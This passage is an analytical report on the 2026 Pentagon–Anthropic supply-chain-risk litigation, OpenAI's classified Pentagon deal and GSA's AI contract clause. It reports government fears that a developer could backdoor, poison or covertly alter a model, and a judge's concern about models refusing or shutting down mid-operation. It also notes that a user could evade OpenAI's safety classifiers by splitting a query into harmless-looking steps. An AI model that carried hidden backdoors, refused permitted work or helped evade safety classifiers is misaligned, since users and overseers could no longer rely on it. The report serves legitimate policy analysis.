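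The emails stayed polite. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail, writing that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In public, both sides were less restrained. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

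Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential.

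Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested.

### The directives and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also ordered companies doing business with the military not to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon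 for up to six months.

The formal paperwork that followed relied on two laws. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter, signed by Hegseth and dated 3 March, under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect the Pentagon's national security systems from tampering by suppliers. Also on 3 March, Hegseth made a second determination under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That Act lets executive agencies exclude a supplier from main contracts and subcontracts, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

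Michael wrote the analysis behind the section 3252 designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He also complained about the company's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, after the designation was complete, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close here".

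Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It asked the federal court in San Francisco to strike down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. It challenged the section 4713 designation directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

On 26 March Lin blocked the measures in her case until she could reach a final decision, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. In that order, they already traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, according to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department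 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

### Does an open restriction make a supplier a risk?

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The courts reached different results on the meaning of "supply chain risk" largely because they applied different statutes.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in months of correspondence. By the summer the government had stopped defending Michael's claim that Anthropic could access a running model. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to do that.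 In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. It did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none, or her reading of section 3252. According to Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

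Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He also found that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas and fellow judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

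Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but this does not resolve Katsas's concern. The model still has the refusals Anthropic trained into it, and a soldier may discover one at a critical moment. The Pentagon's tests reduce that risk, but they cannot cover every situation in a war.

The evidence that Claude Gov would fail in this way is much weaker. The CDC's trouble in 2025 was with the commercial model, and Anthropic fixed it. The two disputed prohibitions were contract terms, which could not make a model shut down. The operation is harder to assess. In the case before Lin, the government cited a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, questioning the use of Claude in an operation. Nobody identified any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. If the D.C. Circuit meant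 the same episode, it gave a great deal of weight to a passing question.

The majority's reasoning could affect developers that have no dispute with the Pentagon. Tillipman saw technical controls as perhaps their best protection, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Act, a developer's ability to block a use of its technology can help justify excluding it as a supplier.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 Act as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252. In her view, the Act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Under her reading, the Pentagon could still reject a supplier whose limits it disliked, but it could not use a law against sabotage to do so.

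### Speech, notice and procedure

Both courts had to apply the same First Amendment, so the difference in statutes cannot explain why they disagreed about it. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but it found no sufficient link between the speech and the action. It concluded that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

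Lin relied on the government's own words to link the punishment to Anthropic's speech. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo Michael cited the company's public statements as a reason for its higher risk level. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Government lawyers answered that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when he turned down its terms. They also argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish speech.

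The point about timing is fair, but the government weakened it in another filing, where its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. That is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's view that the refusal of a contract term was the cause. The courts may differ partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered the designation together with two angry social media posts and a government-wide ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from Pentagon supply chains.

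The courts also split on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Lin held that, without a real emergency, the government had to warn Anthropic and hear its answer before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A warning could have changed the outcome, because Anthropic would have explained that it had no access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit panel held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

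Lin found other faults in the Pentagon's use of section 3252. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He asserted that none were available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The rules also required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Central review within a developer would prevent the same person from both negotiating and assessing the risk. Michael's memo was also dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result, which led Lin to conclude that the stated reasons were a pretext.

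The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin ruled that nine departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. She found too little evidence that five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had made a final decision. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers because it had barely argued the point. Lin set aside the designation and barred the agencies from carrying out the measures, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

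### The right to refuse and the power to exclude

Lin had described the dispute in March, in the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic insisted that the government promise not to use Claude for two purposes the company considered unsafe, but the Pentagon maintained that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

The government's strongest argument is practical. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, and elected officials answer for how the military uses it, while a supplier answers mainly to its owners. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, made this argument after the August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that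 arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic argued that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The company did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, but it objected to a punishment that extended to customers and agencies with no part in the dispute. After the May hearing, the law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

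The government answered that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. This is a real difficulty, since Claude reached the Pentagon through Palantir. But Michael's memo did not give this reason, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules for barring contractors also restrict subcontracts. Those rules would have given Anthropic a hearing first.

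The administration's later conduct fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic might be a saboteur. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House staff. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Those dealings are more consistent with the narrower worry that the D.C. Circuit accepted. An agency might reasonably use a model to look for software flaws, where a refusal causes some delay, and still not want to depend on it in combat.

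### The rehearing request

Lin's order remains in force after the September ruling and still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, the boycott by contractors and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work under the 2018 Act. Contractors face some uncertainty about how widely this exclusion applies. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The firm also thought the Pentagon might be exceeding its authority by suggesting that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a government contract.

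On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, meaning by the full D.C. Circuit instead of a three-judge panel. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts on speech and notice gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

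### What the refusal cost

In the California case, Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". By that estimate, the measures would cost Anthropic at least ten times the $200 million maximum value of its July 2025 award.

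These are Anthropic's own estimates of what would happen if the measures took full effect. Lin blocked the measures within a month. Military Times reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of a planned public offering. The government pointed to news reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June. Lin gave them little weight because they covered a period when her injunction was in force.

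The documented losses are smaller and more specific. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying associated with it. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the General Services Administration removed the company from its AI platform and its main purchasing schedule. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Accounts conflict on whether the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that it did so after the March designation, but government lawyers later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

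Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. The associations feared that the government could treat any member as it had treated Anthropic, without findings or a hearing.

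## OpenAI: accepting "all lawful purposes" while keeping technical controls

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had kept the two limits Anthropic had insisted on and added a third. It planned to enforce them mainly through technical controls it would run itself. It published a few paragraphs of the contract and within days negotiated changes after criticism from staff, customers and lawyers.

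### Three days in February

OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a newsletter post by thezvi that draws partly on private sources, reports that talks on the classified terms began on Wednesday 25 February and ended that Friday. Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum the day before the talks began. OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic, so it negotiated without knowing exactly what Anthropic had turned down.

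On Friday afternoon, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a company-wide meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. He had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week. He announced the deal on X a few hours after the meeting. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports that two of the company's national security officials, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, also spoke at the meeting. Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for company leaders, who worried that AI-driven spying could threaten democracy but accepted that intelligence officers need to watch adversaries abroad. OpenAI's red line covers only domestic surveillance.

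Most employees therefore learned of the deal when it was nearly finished. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the two sides had not yet signed a formal contract, although the contract document The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February.

It is unclear who approved the agreement. Altman announced it, and he and Mulligan defended it in public, but neither OpenAI's account nor Goldman's report mentions a review by the board or any of its committees. OpenAI may have held one without announcing it, but the reviewers would have had at most three days, with the terms still under negotiation.

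### The published terms

OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. On 28 February it published two paragraphs of contract language and described the other safeguards in its own words, so only those paragraphs are direct evidence of what the Pentagon accepted.

Under the any-lawful-use term that opens the first paragraph, a breach would be an unlawful use, which Pentagon lawyers, inspectors or a court would normally establish. OpenAI might see a suspicious request, but it would then have to argue about the law with its own customer. As thezvi points out, Altman has taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. He has said that OpenAI does not get to interpret the law, and also that it would refuse an unconstitutional order whatever the Pentagon thought.

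The rest of the quoted text refers to existing law and policy. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which has no such condition. Any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must also pass the testing required by the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. In intelligence work, the Pentagon must follow the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and an executive order, and it may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Pentagon runs the weapons tests and applies the surveillance rules, so it would usually be the first to know of a breach and might be the only party to know. If OpenAI found out, it could object, block similar requests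 or end the contract.

Cloud-only deployment is easier to check. OpenAI will not put its models on edge devices, which can include aircraft and drones. To get around this, the Pentagon would need its own copy of a model, which OpenAI could refuse to supply. OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model on the device. This argument works for a drone that must operate without a connection, but it is less convincing if a model in a data centre can choose targets and send them to the drone over a network. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because the military would run such models in the cloud anyway.

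OpenAI relies most heavily on its safety stack. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026), classifiers will check prompts from Pentagon users and block any that seem to cross a red line, and OpenAI may also train the models to resist such requests. Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, it could detect a breach and stop it immediately, which Anthropic could not do once Claude was running on a Pentagon system.

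However, the two published paragraphs contain no clause giving OpenAI this control, though the full contract may well have one. The document dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept. The disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause suggests that the Pentagon wanted this layer weaker. OpenAI calls that text a draft, but The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

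OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". Under the February document, the engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They might notice misuse that a classifier misses and report it to cleared colleagues. But their job is to make the customer's project succeed, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling an executive without clearance what they saw.

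OpenAI's last resort would be to terminate the contract, which it says it could do if the Pentagon violated the terms, though it does not expect this to happen. OpenAI would first have to discover the violation. It has not published the termination clause, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice it must give or who decides whether a violation has occurred.

### The staff letter and the amendment

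Before the deal, many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which supported Anthropic's refusal and opposed the Pentagon's move to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Some employees then criticised the agreement under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI models with human intentions, said OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and added "window dressing" to make the deal look more restrictive. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it. Customers also reacted, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store.

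On Saturday, Altman said the deal "was definitely rushed". By Monday he was telling staff in a memo that the company should not have hurried and that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. He maintained that he had wanted to calm a dispute that might end with the government nationalising an AI company or forcing one to supply its technology. OpenAI had also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. thezvi believes Altman was sincere about this, but that signing so quickly weakened Anthropic's position. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the companies could have stood together but had let the administration play them off against one another.

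On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract language under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. Mulligan named the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

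This exclusion may not cover every part of the military that does related work. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command has shared a leader with the NSA, but it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the new wording a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. He was puzzled that the Pentagon had accepted it just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, had described the original deal as the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If both men are right, Anthropic negotiated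 for months without getting the surveillance limit that OpenAI obtained through a weekend of public criticism.

### Testing the terms on purchased location data

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, says in an analysis quoted by thezvi that current law lets intelligence agencies analyse commercial data about Americans without a warrant. His example is a query asking the model which people in Tulsa visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York. If a military office bought a commercial database of phone locations and an analyst ran this query on it, the search would cover thousands of Americans.

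The original terms would probably not have prohibited the query. The any-lawful-use term permits it, and the surveillance paragraph mostly requires compliance with laws that already allow it. The Pentagon could argue that the ban on "unconstrained monitoring" does not cover a search with a stated purpose. Mulligan conceded that weekend that OpenAI could not prevent an agency from buying commercial datasets, but insisted that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote on social media that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance, TechRadar reported. OpenAI could still have set a classifier to refuse the query, provided the Pentagon accepted the refusal.

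Most people would read the amended terms as a ban on the query, since they mention commercially acquired data. Carson thinks the terms go further than current law if the Pentagon applies them in good faith. He then considers how a hostile government lawyer might argue that they allow the query. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so the lawyer would argue that analysing purchased records falls outside it. "Tracking" suggests following a particular person over time, and "monitoring" also suggests continuous activity, but the analyst ran a single search with no named target. The lawyer could also argue that "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition. Carson says only that the Pentagon might make these arguments.

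The exclusion of intelligence agencies would be more reliable in some cases. If the analyst worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which reportedly buys this kind of data, OpenAI could refuse access without interpreting the query. The exclusion would not apply to an analyst at an ordinary military command.

A contract could flatly ban using the system to analyse bulk data about Americans, whatever the source and even if the law allows it. The query would plainly breach that clause, however the lawyer defined surveillance. Anthropic seems to have wanted something close to this. According to thezvi, the company offered late in the talks to allow some work under the surveillance act, but would not agree to large-scale analysis of third-party and public data on Americans, which the Pentagon insisted on.

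Even so, a flat ban would not stop the analyst from typing the query. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have learned of the breach. OpenAI's classifiers might catch the query, but they could miss it if the analyst split it into harmless-looking steps or if the data did not show whose phones were involved. A flat ban enforced by a working classifier would give the best protection, because OpenAI could block the query and would have an undisputed right to do so.

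### Technical control and contract wording

Critics objected most to the way the contract depends on current law. OpenAI publicly replied that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon would have to meet today's standards even if the rules changed. Bullock disagreed about weapons, because the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants and he saw nothing in the released text that permanently held it to the current ones. He thought the contract did seem to tie the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. thezvi reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the dated reference to Directive 3000.09 might freeze the weapons policy but the surveillance paragraph freezes nothing. Astral Codex Ten's post *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law does not usually work the way OpenAI hopes and that existing law has wide gaps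 anyway.

The March amendment does not settle this, because its main restriction begins "Consistent with applicable laws". If the critics are right, Congress or the Pentagon could widen what the military may do with OpenAI's models without changing the contract.

OpenAI's better reply is that contract wording matters less than control of the system. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," Mulligan wrote. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had expected too much from its contract, since any supplier depends to some extent on how the Pentagon interprets the terms. A classifier also has an advantage if the law changes, because it keeps blocking the same requests until OpenAI alters it.

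OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's existing one. thezvi replied that Anthropic already had model refusals, classifiers and its own engineers in place. Evidence that later came out in Anthropic's court case partly supports OpenAI, since the two prohibitions did depend on the usage policy. But OpenAI has given the public little evidence of how strong its own controls are beyond its own description. It told Kahn that government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. Some employees and outside analysts proposed that independent lawyers read the whole contract and report to concerned staff, which would have kept the text confidential.

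The technical approach may also have a legal weakness. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about wording because they believed that, under an any-lawful-use term, a supplier could not legally build its safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests unless the contract specifically prohibited them. thezvi does not vouch for this legal theory, and Tillipman considers the question open. If it is correct, OpenAI's stack can enforce only the limits already in its contract, so vague contract terms also weaken the stack.

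Altman has suggested that commercial leverage will fill the gap. Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that he told employees on 3 March he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That leverage lasts only while the Pentagon has no equally good supplier with fewer restrictions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic in September makes it less secure.

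At the same meeting, Altman said that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" and that staff could not weigh in on whether a particular strike was good or bad (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*). He had argued on X that elected leaders, not technology executives, should hold this power. A company can, without contradiction, leave the choice of missions to the government and still refuse whole categories of use. But a classifier needs a threshold for borderline requests, and the OpenAI employees who set it will sometimes affect what a military user can do.

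### The agreements of 1 May 2026

The Pentagon reached agreements with seven or eight other companies, depending on the report, on 1 May 2026. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, but it is unclear whether the new suppliers received them. The evidence on competitors' safety terms is mostly indirect.

Lewin said that xAI had accepted the same legal references and "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms" as OpenAI. He was speaking before the March amendment, so his statement does not show whether xAI also got the stronger language on surveillance. Google's April terms reportedly require it to adjust its filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it has full discretion over its own. If both accounts are accurate, the Pentagon was offering suppliers different terms by the end of April.

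The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies' agreements lack one, because as of September the government had not released the documents covering their classified deployments.

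## The US government's standard contract clause for AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each negotiated individual deals with the Pentagon. Civilian agencies usually buy commercial software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which writes standard clauses for whole categories of contracts. On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed such a clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It would have licensed agencies to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, and a narrower clause took effect on 19 October.

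### What a standard clause leaves to a developer's reviewers

A developer's internal reviewers are useful largely because they can attach conditions to a sale, such as requiring the customer to accept the usage policy or approving the sale only for certain purposes. A standard clause leaves little room for this, because the buyer writes the terms beforehand and offers the same ones to every supplier, who must accept them or give up the sales.

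GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would also have overridden any conflicting policy, term or commercial agreement of the contractor or of the company that supplied the AI. A developer could still have published its usage policy, but the policy would not have bound an agency on any point where the clause differed.

The draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change certain sections for a single order, including the section that contained the licence and the refusal ban. They could not change the rules on foreign AI, political neutrality or government testing. A developer's reviewers could therefore have approved a sale on condition that the agency dropped the refusal ban for that order. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, expected most agencies to take the standard terms without negotiating,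 and thought large suppliers with government divisions would cope better than small ones.

The clause covers purchases through GSA, so it does not govern the prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed in 2025. Spending through GSA's contracts still totals tens of billions of dollars a year, and Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, thinks other agencies are likely to copy the clause.

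### The draft of 6 March

GSA meant to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide programme for buying commercial products and services. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA released the draft as part of a routine update to the programme, not through formal rulemaking. GSA gave suppliers two weeks to comment and later extended the deadline.

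The licence was irrevocable for the length of the contract and covered "any lawful Government purpose", the standard that Defense Secretary Hegseth had set for Pentagon contracts in January. A supplier could not have withdrawn the licence over a lawful use it objected to.

Under the refusal ban, an AI system could not decline to produce an output or carry out an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If a classifier between the user and the model blocked a lawful request on policy grounds, the supplier would have had to lift the block, but it would not have had to change a model that declined because of its training.

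Tillipman points out that suppliers cannot always tell the two sources of refusal apart. The distinction would also have given developers a reason to move refusals from classifiers into training, where they are harder to adjust for one customer. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies mainly on classifiers, the kind of control GSA's draft would have restricted.

Suppliers filter some requests, such as medical or legal questions, because they do not trust the model to answer correctly, and others to protect their reputation. The ban covered both kinds of filter, but another part of the draft required truthful answers. If a supplier removed a filter, its model might then have given wrong answers confidently, and Tillipman notes that the draft did not settle who would bear the loss if an agency relied on one. The ban also applied to image recognition and autonomous systems, where a limit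 may be part of the safety engineering.

The government would have owned everything its staff put into an AI system and everything the system produced for them, including logs and metadata. It would also have owned any version customised for it, but the supplier would have kept the underlying model. The clause would have barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve models, or to guide their marketing and business strategy.

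Under an "eyes off" rule, a supplier's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each occasion. This protects confidential work, but it would also have made it hard for a developer to investigate whether an agency was breaking the developer's usage policy.

Contractors could use only American AI, with no components that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. Tillipman asks whether a US company's model would count as American if the company trained it on data processed overseas. A supplier had to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the relevant records for at least 90 days.

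### A document tool built on another company's model

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI from a larger provider, under an online agreement it accepted with a click and cannot negotiate. Tillipman has a similar example, in which the tool is little more than an interface to Anthropic's model Claude. The model provider has no contract with the government and may not know about the sale. Under the March draft, the small company would still have been responsible for the provider's compliance.

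It would have had to make promises such as these:

- The department may use the tool for any lawful purpose. The company can pass on only the rights it has, and the provider's usage policy limits those rights.
- The tool will not refuse requests because of the provider's discretionary policies. If a clerk uploads a veteran's medical file and asks whether a dose was safe, the provider's filter may block the answer, and the company cannot switch the filter off.
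- Nobody will train a model on the department's files, and the provider will delete its copies when the contract ends. The company must certify the deletion in writing without access to the provider's servers.
- The model contains no foreign components. The company would have to take the provider's word for this.
- The department will hear of a security incident within 72 hours of its discovery. If the provider discovers it, the company depends on the provider to pass on the news in time.
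- The department will receive notice within seven days when the company identifies a change that makes the model noticeably more biased or weakens its safety guardrails. Providers may update their models without explaining what changed.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false promise could owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers have an incentive to bring cases, and Tillipman expects them to target the company that holds the contract, since it is easier to reach than the provider that runs the model. She accepts GSA's reason for wanting to cover more than the seller, because a clause that binds only the seller gives little protection if the main risks come from the underlying model.

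The example also shows that central review can miss a sale, because the model's developer would never have received a government contract that another company signed. To control such sales, the developer's reviewers would have to decide in advance which government terms resellers may accept, and write those limits into the reseller agreement.

### From the March draft to the clause in force

GSA published its revision on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The revision narrowed the subject from all AI to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. GSA issued a final version with further changes on 28 September.

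| Provision | March draft | June revision | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, except in common products or for "incidental" functions | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Cut back | No return to the March licence reported |
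| Refusals on policy grounds | Banned | Ban dropped | No return of the ban reported |
| Precedence over commercial terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance by suppliers | Contractor responsible | Contractor responsible, and must obtain attestations from suppliers | Contractor responsible, with duties passed on only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US companies | Preference for US systems, plus disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
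| Government data | Broad ownership, with "usage context" undefined | Supplier keeps its own background data, "usage context" still undefined | "Usage context" defined, more protection for suppliers' property |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours | Same deadline, including incidents at third parties | Same deadline, only if government data may be affected |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Duty to ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
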